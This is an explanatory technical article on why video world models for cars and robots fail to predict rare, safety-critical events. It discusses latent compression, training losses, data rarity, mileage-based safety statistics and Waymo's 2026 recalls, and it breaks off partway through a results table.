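# Why world models trained on video miss rare, safety-critical events, and what that means for robots and vehicles

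## How a video world model works and how an agent uses it

A video world model is a neural network that learns from recorded footage to predict how a scene will change, usually given the action that a vehicle or robot is about to take. Engineers want such models so that the vehicle or robot can practise in predicted scenes, because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But the models often fail on the rare events that do the most harm, such as an imminent collision or a grasp that begins to slip. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the compression of video into a compact code, others the scarcity of accidents in the footage, and others a tendency of prediction itself to favour the usual outcome.

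*世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality and rehearses events in it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to deep learning with a program that could practise a video game inside its own simulation, or "dream", of the game.

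By late 2026 the field has several leading systems. Google DeepMind released a preview of Genie 4 in October, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents it as an interactive simulator that runs in real time. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Genie 4 generated footage of the humanoid robot Apollo playing a board game. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents one family of models for both robots and driving, and a version of it was first in RoboArena, a ranking of robot-control models, when NVIDIA wrote the report. Xiaomi's Auto World Model 2.0 uses a single architecture for cars and robots (凤凰网, *小米发布Xiaomi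 Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun chairs, released H-JEPA in October, and 科技日报 reports that it raised planning success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. These developers publish results on different tests, so the list is not a ranking.

### One dashcam clip, from pixels to prediction

GAIA-2, a driving model from the British company Wayve, is no longer new, but it is a convenient example because its paper, *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the dimensions of every part. A clip of 24 frames, roughly a second of dashcam video, contains about 31 million numbers, since each frame measures 448 by 960 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A network called the encoder turns these into a latent, the compressed code the model works with. The latent for this clip is a grid 14 cells high and 30 wide, repeated for three steps in time, with 64 numbers in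 each cell. That comes to about 81,000 numbers, a 384-fold reduction.

Each cell therefore represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over eight consecutive frames. A distant pedestrian can fit inside one patch. How the developers trained the encoder determines whether the cell's 64 numbers still contain any information about that pedestrian.

Some notation helps here. Write $x_t$ for the frame at time $t$ (in GAIA-2, a block of eight frames) and $E$ for the encoder. The latent is then $z_t = E(x_t)$. A second network, the decoder $D$, turns a latent back into a picture, $\hat{x}_t = D(z_t)$, and the encoder and decoder together go by the name of tokenizer or autoencoder. Between them sits the dynamics model, which does the predicting. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, write it as a probability distribution,

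$$p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}, a_{1:t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. In words: given all the latents so far and all the actions so far, how likely is each possible next latent?

GAIA-2's dynamics model has 8.4 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its encoder. It receives the action as two numbers, the car's speed and the curvature of its path. Users can also specify the weather, the country, the lanes and the positions of other road users. From the same second of video, the model generates one future if the car brakes and a different one if it holds its speed.

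To look further ahead, the model feeds its own predictions back in as input. It predicts $z_{t+1}$, adds that latent to the sequence, predicts $z_{t+2}$, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Real camera images enter only at the start, so a motorcycle that drops out of the latent at the second step is also missing from the input to the third. The decoder can then turn the whole chain into video, but this step is optional because a computer comparing possible actions may work directly on the latents.

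### Training the latent to rebuild the picture, or to be predictable

Most video world models use an autoencoder trained for reconstruction, as Scardecchia and Yang report. The developers pass a frame through the encoder and then the decoder, measure how much the result differs from the original, and adjust both networks to reduce that difference, called the reconstruction loss. The loss usually combines a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a "perceptual" term, which compares features that another network extracts from the two pictures. The video generator in Cosmos 3, a current example, works on the latents of an existing autoencoder that compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 32 along each side of the picture. NVIDIA kept that encoder frozen while training the rest, so nothing the dynamics model learned could change what the latents contain. Reconstruction is useful because the prediction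 ends as a video that a person or another program can inspect. But because the loss measures differences between pictures, an object that covers few pixels contributes little to it.

To learn a predictive latent, developers encode the present moment and the next one, and train a predictor to get from $z_t$ and $a_t$ to $z_{t+1}$. They train the encoder at the same time to produce latents that are easy to predict, and no decoder has to rebuild the frame. Models of this type are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. They need a safeguard against collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every frame, so the next latent is perfectly predictable but useless. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) guards against collapse by requiring the latents to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, and trains the model to predict latents and generate actions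 together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, LeWAM raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with much physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32.3 times faster. The speed comes partly from the fact that such a latent may leave out detail that is hard to predict, which can include a sudden event.

The two aims are compatible. Scardecchia and Yang trained autoencoders on a weighted sum, $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{temp}$, where the first term is the reconstruction loss, the second encourages useful structure over time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They also gave the decoder a past frame as input. On videos of robot arms, world models built on these latents had 15–24% lower pixel and perceptual errors over long rollouts and in unfamiliar conditions, for the same training budget. The errors are averages, with dangerous moments not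 reported separately, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to hazards.

### Regression and diffusion as ways of predicting

Suppose a cyclist is heading for a traffic island and is equally likely to pass it on the left or the right. A regression model makes a single prediction, and its training penalises the squared distance between that prediction and the true outcome. The midpoint between the two paths has the lowest average penalty, so the model predicts that the cyclist will ride into the island, even though the cyclist will pass it on one side. Many world models for robots learn this way. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the mean squared error between predicted and actual next state among the standard training losses.

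Developers train a diffusion model to remove random noise that they have added to real examples. To sample a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until one definite future remains, such as the cyclist on the left. Different starting noise can put the cyclist on the right. GAIA-2 uses a closely related method, flow matching. Russell and colleagues blend the true future latent $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ in the proportion $\tau x + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real future. The loss is again a squared error, but the averaging now applies to the direction of each small step, and from different starting points the steps can lead to different, unblurred scenes.

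Mei and colleagues find that diffusion and flow matching now dominate video generation. This is an improvement for predicting hazards, but a small number of samples can still miss one. If the model assigns a collision a 1% probability, about one sample in a hundred will show it, and someone who draws ten samples will see no collision about nine times in ten. This assumes that the 1% is accurate.

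### What an agent does with the predictions

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes three ways a world model can influence decisions: planning, training and testing. A hazard missing from the model causes harm at a different point in each.

In planning, the model runs while the robot or car is operating. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, obtains a rollout for each, scores the predicted outcomes and picks the best. LeWAM does this when it evaluates sampled actions with its latent dynamics. If the hazard is missing from the rollout, the dangerous action scores the same as a safe one, or better if it is quicker. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that approaches a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path,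 and the delay before the motors respond leaves too little time to stop. A planner that replans from each new camera image may still recover if the obstacle reappears in the latent state early enough.

Before deployment, a world model can help train a policy, the network that turns observations into actions. The policy practises on predicted trajectories and receives a reward or a penalty for the predicted results. If no car door ever opens in the predicted world, a driving policy that passes close to parked cars saves time and meets no penalty, so training reinforces the habit. The finished policy may never use the world model again, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it can retain the biases of the experience on which it trained. Installing a better world model later would not correct the policy without further training. Mei and colleagues note that generated videos of failures can also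 teach a robot to correct its mistakes. This requires a model that can generate those failures.

In testing, the policy already exists, and the world model replaces the real road or workbench. The policy acts, the model generates what the sensors would pick up next, and the policy acts again. This is called closed-loop simulation. Waymo generates both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements by laser), and its engineers can replay a recorded drive with different driving to check, for example, whether the car could safely have driven more confidently where it had yielded. If the simulation leaves out the cyclist who would have crossed the car's path, the more confident drive passes the test. The omission changes the judgment of the people who decide whether the software is ready for the road, rather than any single action of the car.

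A collision rate from simulation includes only the collisions that the simulator can produce. That limit applies to Xiaomi's own figures for 1,000 closed-loop scenarios, reported by 凤凰网. A driving system connected to its world model had a collision rate of 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for another system, or about four collisions against twelve. Robotics has a similar difficulty when a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, is used to judge from the predicted video whether the robot succeeded. If the video shows a cup staying in the gripper when it would really have slipped, the robot will pass. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluation is more valuable when the evaluating model is independent of the system under test. A policy and a simulator trained on the same footage may well lack the same events.

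### What makes an event a rare hazard

A rare hazard is an event that is infrequent in the training footage and severe in its consequences. Only frequency depends on the footage; snow, for example, is rare in video from Phoenix and common in video from Norway. An event can have one property without the other. Red lights are common in city driving, so a model has plenty of examples, but running one can kill someone. Waymo has generated a scene with a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, who is much rarer than other pedestrians but no more dangerous. It has also simulated a vehicle driving towards the car in the wrong direction, which is both infrequent and severe.

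Rarity is easy to confuse with small size in the image and with unpredictability, but the three are distinct. A distant traffic light covers only a few pixels but appears in many city clips. Leaves blowing in the wind are common and harmless, though their exact motion is almost unpredictable. A broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, another of Waymo's scenes, is large and stationary but very rare.

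Often, though, an event has all of these properties. A child who runs out between parked cars is at first a few pixels of hair or sleeve, gives little warning, and appears in very little recorded driving. If a world model fails to predict that child, the failure alone doesn't show which property was responsible. The cause could be the few pixels (the compression explanation), the scarce examples (the data explanation), or the lack of warning (the prediction explanation). To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary one property and hold the others fixed, for instance by testing the model on the truck, which is rare but neither small nor hard to predict.

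## Why infrequent events carry so much of the risk

Developers usually train a world model to reduce its average prediction error. A model can do well on that measure and still fail to predict a child stepping out from between parked cars, because events like this are too rare to affect the average much. Yet these events can account for most of the harm to people on the road.

### Counting harm and counting error

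The expected harm per hour of driving is a sum over all types of event:

$$H = \sum_i f_i\, s_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often events of type $i$ occur per hour and $s_i$ is how severe they are. Suppose that event A, a scraped kerb, happens once in 100 hours and does 1 unit of harm. Event B, a collision with a pedestrian, happens once in 100,000 hours and does 5,000 units. A then contributes 0.01 units of harm per hour and B contributes 0.05. B makes up about 0.1% of the events and 83% of the harm.

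An average training loss has a similar form but different weights:

$$L = \sum_i q_i\, e_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the training footage that shows type $i$ (including uneventful driving), and $e_i$ is the model's average prediction error on that footage. The formula does not include severity. If each event lasts ten seconds, B makes up one part in 36 million of the footage. Even if the model's error on B were a hundred times its usual error, learning to predict B perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.0003%, which is too little for an engineer to notice during training.

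Small objects count for little in the diffusion loss, as they do in the reconstruction loss. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) points out that the diffusion loss gives every location in the latent equal weight, so the background dominates it. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, describes the same problem for driving systems in general. Its example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. If such scenes have probability $p$, getting every one of them wrong adds only an amount of order $p$ to a system's expected loss, so training does little to correct the fault.

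If each error were multiplied by its severity, a single clip of B would count 5,000 times, and the model could reduce its loss by memorising that clip instead of learning what leads to such collisions. Somebody would also have to assign the severities, which aren't always clear from the video.

Suppose a household robot carries cups on 100,000 trips, and a cup slips from its gripper 501 times. In 500 of those slips the cup holds cold water and somebody has to wipe the floor, which is 1 unit of harm each time. In the other, it holds boiling water that scalds a child, which is 2,000 units. That one slip is 0.2% of the slips but causes 80% of the harm. Yet hot and cold water look much alike as they fall, and training a model only to predict the video does nothing to make it give more weight to the boiling water.

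### The curse of rarity

An engineer who has the right weights still has to find enough examples. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that safety-critical events are so infrequent, and can differ in so many ways (weather, road layout, the behaviour of other people), that most driving data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng estimate that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas the usual methods for rebalancing a dataset can handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. The shortage also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

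The way neural networks train makes rare hazards hard to learn. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient from each one, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters. It then changes the parameters in the average of those directions. If only one example in a million contains useful information about a hazard, most batches contain none, and their gradients are mostly noise for learning about that hazard.

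Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the average gradient from the same $n$ examples:

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j\, I_B(X_j).$$

$Y_j$ is the gradient from example $X_j$, and $I_B(X_j)$ is 1 if the example is safety-critical and 0 if it is ordinary, so the estimate $\hat\mu$ ignores the ordinary examples. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of a gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Then both estimates are right on average, but the variance of $\tilde\mu$ is at least $10^r$ times that of $\hat\mu$, where $r = -\log_{10} P(B)$. For an event with probability one in a million, $r$ is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large.

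Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth in variance, which sounds worse than it is because they define rarity $r$ on a logarithmic scale. In terms of the probability itself, the factor is $1/P(B)$. The assumption about ordinary examples fits their task, training simulated cars to provoke dangerous situations, since such a car learns almost nothing from uneventful traffic. It fits world models less well, because they learn most of what they know about roads from uneventful traffic. Discarding that footage would be a mistake, and it would not add any examples of hazards.

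Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, calculate how much data a simple network would need. In their model, 90% of the examples are of one common type that has two equally correct answers, of which the data show one at random. The cyclist heading for the traffic island is a similar case. Each rare example has one correct answer and appears with probability $p$. After $T$ training steps, the useful signal about that rare example has grown to about $pT$. Meanwhile the random answers to the common example have pushed the network back and forth, and this noise has grown to about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is

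$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td},$$

and to bring it up to a fixed level the network needs

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

An event ten times rarer than another requires a hundred times as much training, and one a thousand times rarer requires a million times as much.

They then ask how quickly the total error falls with more data when there are many rare types, some much rarer than others. They assume that the probability of the $i$-th most common type is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means that more of the probability lies in the rare types, the "long tail". The error then falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$, where $T$ is the amount of data. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data when $\beta = 2$ and ten billion times as much when $\beta = 1.25$.

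Liu and Feng maintain that it is not essential whether the distribution has a long tail. This does not conflict with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation, because in both accounts the difficulty of learning a particular hazard depends on that hazard's own probability. The shape of the tail matters in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation only when they add up the errors over all hazards.

The ten-billion figure is calculated for a network with a single hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes, so it is not a forecast for world models. In that calculation, all the noise comes from ambiguity in the common examples. If ordinary events had only one possible outcome, the noise would fade as the network learned them. Traffic video is full of ambiguity, so a similar effect is likely in world models, but its size is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do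 worse than their simple one. They also list several ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, including pre-training on other data and searching a fleet's recordings for rare events.

Near misses are another source of training signal. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that near misses were a thousand times more frequent than crashes in simulated testing. At that ratio, event B would have a near miss every 100 hours, as often as a scraped kerb. Training a driving system on both crashes and near misses improved its safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. Liu also warns of a "seesaw problem", in which training that corrects one fault brings out another, sometimes an entirely new one. This result is for a driving system, whereas a world model must also learn how a near miss would have ended without the successful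 swerve.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Rarity makes hazards difficult to count as well as to learn. Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of causing a death in any given mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, if the miles are independent. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

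Under the rule of three, if an event does not occur in $n$ trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about $3/n$.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its own death rate is below that rate, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 430 million miles. To show that it is ten times safer than average, the fleet would have to drive 2.7 billion miles without a death.

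Liu and Feng call testing on this scale impractical, though large fleets have made it somewhat more feasible. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in late November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would cover 273 million miles in about ten months, but 2.7 billion would take more than eight years. Developers change the software in the meantime, and strictly speaking a safety record applies only to the version that was driven. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorcycles, country roads and drunk drivers, while a city robotaxi faces a different mix of dangers.

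Less severe events allow conclusions sooner because they happen more often. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure can be correct even if the cars handle one particular situation badly every time it occurs.

The same arithmetic applies to simulation and training data. If Xiaomi's driving system had completed its 1,000 simulated scenarios with no collisions instead of four, the result would have shown only that the collision rate was below about 0.3% in scenarios of that kind. To be 95% sure that a collection of footage contains at least one example of event B, a developer needs about 300,000 hours of it.

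### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over two conditions that most drivers would recognise at once. Because the company owns all the vehicles, it carried out the recalls by changing their software and where and when they may drive.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on May 6, covers 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

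NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles over how they handled construction zones. On April 11 and 19, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. By June 29, every driverless vehicle had new software designed to recognise such zones better.

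Rivers reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued another recall, but had no permanent fix by the end of the month.

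Neither the filings nor the news reports attribute any of these failures to a world model. Waymo uses one for simulation, but left the cause field blank in both filings described here. In the flood, the car had detected the water, so the error lay at least partly in how it responded. In *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a commentary on the Chinese site DoNews, Vincent (2026) also cautions against treating the recalls simply as a defect of world models. Vincent suggests that familiar elements such as cones, temporary signs, speed and traffic can combine on the road in ways that cause new failures, even if the training covered each of them.

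Rare events, then, need not be exotic. Roadworks are common across a country, but a given car seldom meets a lane closed in exactly this way. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries on another. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so their miles are not independent, and a long clean mileage record is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

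### Common crashes, repeatable failures and one-off events

Rare, severe events do not necessarily account for most of the expected harm, so their share has to be measured. If event B did 500 units of harm instead of 5,000, it would account for a third of the total, and the scraped kerbs for the rest.

Traffic deaths are rare per mile, but many happen in familiar circumstances. About a hundred people a day died on US roads in 2025. *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*, in Roads & Bridges, cites NHTSA's finding that young, impaired and unbelted drivers are over-represented in fatal crashes that involve speeding. A developer could prevent a great deal of harm by handling these ordinary cases well, without anticipating something as rare as an aeroplane on the road. This argument is weaker for robotaxis, because they can't drive drunk and can be programmed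 to keep to the speed limit. Without the usual human errors, unusual situations probably make up a larger share of the remaining crashes.

How rare an event is also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Pedestrians in the road are common, but it is rare for one to be wearing a long coat and half hidden by a bus at dusk. If a system fails in that scene because it cannot recognise people whose legs are hidden, the useful category is people whose legs are hidden, which is much more common than the exact scene.

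Mobileye has built its approach on this idea. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) separates failures that recur across many similar scenes from "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they are very unlikely to happen again. A program named Meteor looks for the recurring failures. It examines a failure, proposes an explanation in words (such as the hidden legs), and searches millions of hours of driving data for matching scenes, using queries like "torso visible, no legs". If the driving system does significantly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training. When real examples run out, Mobileye generates synthetic ones.

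In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the aim as

$$\min_\theta \max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a type of scenario, $G(s)$ supplies variations on it, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the system's output $f_\theta(x)$ for a scene $x$ and the correct answer $y$. Training reduces the average error on the worst scenario, however rarely it occurs. Averaging over variations prevents one mislabelled clip from dominating training, as it could if training focused on the single worst example.

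This removes frequency from the weighting without adding severity. A system that often mistakes a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle could have a larger error there than on the fallen motorcyclist, and under the formula it would train more on bags. To minimise harm, Mobileye would have to multiply the error by both the frequency and the severity of each scenario. Its posts on Meteor also contain no measurement of how much safer the resulting system is.

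Developers can sensibly leave black swans out of training, since they can hardly collect variations of an event that happens once, but these events still add to the expected harm. A thousand types of event that each occur once in 100 million hours will together occur once in 100,000 hours, as often as event B. A car therefore needs some response that works even when it hasn't correctly predicted the particular event. With Waymo's June software, for example, the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, before it is certain.

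## The view that compression discards the hazard

One explanation is that the encoder discards the hazard. The camera records a child between parked cars, but the encoder gives that moment almost the same latent as an empty gap, even if the footage contains many such children. The dynamics model gets information about the video only from the latents. If two clips have the same latents and the car takes the same actions, then $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$ is the same for both, however many parameters the dynamics model has.

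Every encoder has to leave something out. Encoders trained to reconstruct video tend to discard details that change few pixels, and those trained to predict it tend to discard what is hard to predict. A sudden hazard often fits both descriptions while it is still far enough away to brake for.

### What squared error keeps

The simplest autoencoder is linear. Its encoder multiplies the frame by one matrix to get $K$ numbers, and its decoder multiplies those by another matrix to get a picture. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, build on a known result: the matrices with the lowest squared error are those of principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern of pixels along which the frames vary most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on, and it keeps the first $K$. The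 error is the variance of the patterns left out,

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \sum_{i>K} \sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the $i$-th pattern.

To see where a rare hazard comes in this order, take an object that is either in the frame or not. If it appears in a share $p$ of the frames and changes the pixel values by $u$, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\,\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes over all pixels.

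Suppose a greyscale frame measures 512 by 320 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. A child 12 pixels wide and 30 high covers 360 pixels, each of which differs from the background by 0.5, so $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 90$. If the child appears in one frame in 10,000, the variance is about 0.009. A passing cloud that darkens every pixel by only 0.1, in half the frames, has a variance of about 410, roughly 45,000 times as much. Most of that gap comes from the child's rarity, but even a child who appeared in half the frames would have a variance of only 22.5, an eighteenth of the cloud's. Children also appear in different parts of the picture, which divides this small variance among many patterns.

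Balestriero and LeCun used small photographs of everyday objects to test how much this order matters. They removed part of the variation from the pictures and trained a classifier to name the object. The classifier was right 45% of the time with only the top patterns, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% of the time with only the bottom patterns, which explained 20%. Autoencoders learned the top patterns first and the more useful bottom patterns last. On a task with ten classes, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error gave classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a latent contains the objects that matter.

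The mismatch was worse for realistic photographs than for objects on plain backgrounds. With plain backgrounds, a latent one-fifth the size of the input was enough to serve both purposes well. But the main object in a photograph is usually large, so these figures do not show what happens to small objects.

Real tokenizers are not linear either, and most also train on a perceptual loss. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for an encoder with enough capacity, the linear analysis holds at the start of training, but holds throughout only if the decoder is linear.

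### The child's share of the loss

The same child covers 0.22% of the image. If the child is visible throughout one clip in 10,000, those pixels supply about $0.0022 \times 0.0001$, or two ten-millionths, of the terms in the loss. At half the distance, the child would measure 24 by 60 pixels and supply four times as many terms, so the child's share of the loss terms grows as the car gets closer and has less room to stop.

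A tokenizer like GAIA-2's, however, would divide this frame into 160 cells of 32 by 32 pixels and give each cell its own 64 numbers, so the sky would not use up the numbers needed to encode the child. The child could fill 35% of one cell. The same network encodes every cell, so what it learns from adults, dogs and bollards also helps it encode a child. Small size is therefore a weaker reason for losing the child here than in a linear autoencoder.

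The dynamics model is trained on a loss averaged over all the cells, so the background still dominates. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *ConsisDrive*, blame this for videos in which pedestrians' appearance changes from frame to frame. Their remedy is to count only the cells inside labelled boxes on some training steps. This changes the diffusion loss but not the encoder's. ConsisDrive is therefore evidence that averaging degrades small objects in the generated video, but not that the encoder has discarded them.

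### How a predictive latent can lose whatever moves

With a predictive latent, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. Training can therefore lower the error either by improving the predictor or by changing the latent so that there is less to predict.

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, analyse the second way for robot models that learn to predict latents and actions together. They split the next latent into three parts,

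$$z_{t+1} = \alpha_s S + \alpha_d D_{t+1} + \alpha_n \epsilon_t.$$

Here $S$ is the static content of the scene, $D$ is the motion that follows from the robot's actions, and $\epsilon$ is whatever nobody could have predicted. The three coefficients set how strongly each part figures in the latent. Now leave out the noise and consider the laziest possible predictor, which copies the current latent. The static part cancels, and the error is

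$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t\rVert^2 = \alpha_d^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert D_{t+1} - D_t\rVert^2.$$

The error falls to zero if $\alpha_d = 0$, that is, if the latent encodes only the background. Suppose the latent has a total variance of 1 and the moving part at one step is unrelated to the moving part at the next. The error is then 1 for a latent with half its variance in the moving part, 0.2 for one with a tenth, and 0 for one that contains only buildings and parked cars.

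An encoder can drop moving objects even with the usual safeguards against collapse. LeWAM, for example, requires latents to have a Gaussian spread, but streets differ from clip to clip, so latents that encode only the street can still meet that requirement. Another safeguard takes the targets from a second copy of the encoder, which slowly follows the first. If the first encoder drops moving objects, the copy eventually drops them too.

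Copying is a crude way to predict. A perfect predictor would have no error on motion that follows from known actions, so it would gain nothing by dropping $D$. Its remaining error would be $\alpha_n^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2$, so training would still push the encoder to discard the unpredictable part. That part includes a child who runs out without warning, at the moment the child appears.

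In their training runs, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the latents' variance came from change over time. That share shrank quickly, even though the latents remained diverse overall. Their fix gives errors in change over time twice the weight of errors in the average, and ignores image patches in which almost nothing changes. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, the new weighting raised the success rate from 30.43% to 35.50%, and also ignoring the nearly static patches raised it to 36.90%. The slow-feature problem therefore accounted for only a small part of the failures. A larger model trained with the same recipe, far more data and an encoder already trained on other video reached 84.46%.

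### Moving objects lost against still backgrounds

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, isolated the effect of the background in a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube. They trained LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with the Gaussian safeguard, on two versions of the same recordings. In one, they replaced the distant background with a photograph that differed between recordings but stayed fixed within each. The arm, the cube and the physics stayed the same, but planning success fell from 74% to 52% with the photographs.

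They also trained a probe, a small network that estimates a quantity from the finished latent. Its average error for the cube's position rose from 1.3 to 10.5 centimetres. A robot with an error of that size could easily close its gripper beside the cube.

The repair trains the model to match its predicted change with the true next frame rather than with other frames of the same recording. Because these frames share a background, the model can't use it to tell them apart. The training also gives partial credit to frames with similar motion. Success with the photographs rose to 78%, and success on a set of tasks with several objects rose from 14% to 54%. A model that used a large pretrained image encoder reached 68% on the second set but took about a hundred times as long to plan. The repair assumes a still background, which limits its use for cars, because their cameras move with them.

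Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same loss in two other methods, which learn to pick out the true next latent from wrong ones. They added a noise pattern, fixed within each video like dust on a lens, to videos of a moving dot and of a real pendulum. When the wrong latents came from other videos, the encoder could identify the right one by its noise pattern. As the noise grew stronger, the accuracy of probes for the dot's position and the pendulum's angle fell to little better than guessing. Using more or longer videos did not help.

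A shortage of data does not explain that last finding, because the videos showed the motion in every frame. Gulati and Nemenman repaired the latent by drawing the wrong answers from the same video. This works only if each video covers much of the possible motion. A clip of a child who stays on the kerb has no frame of the child in the road to use as a wrong answer.

In *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), the object lost in compression is sometimes the hazard. The researchers built simple video games, including a version of Pong and a game in which a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus. They generated ten million episodes to train each model, then used probes to measure what the latent contained. In the table, a score of 0 means the probe read the value perfectly, and 1 means it did no better than always guessing the average.

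| Model | Ball (Pong) | Bats (Pong) | Scoreboard (Pong) | Cactus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| LeWorldModel, settings tuned for each game | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

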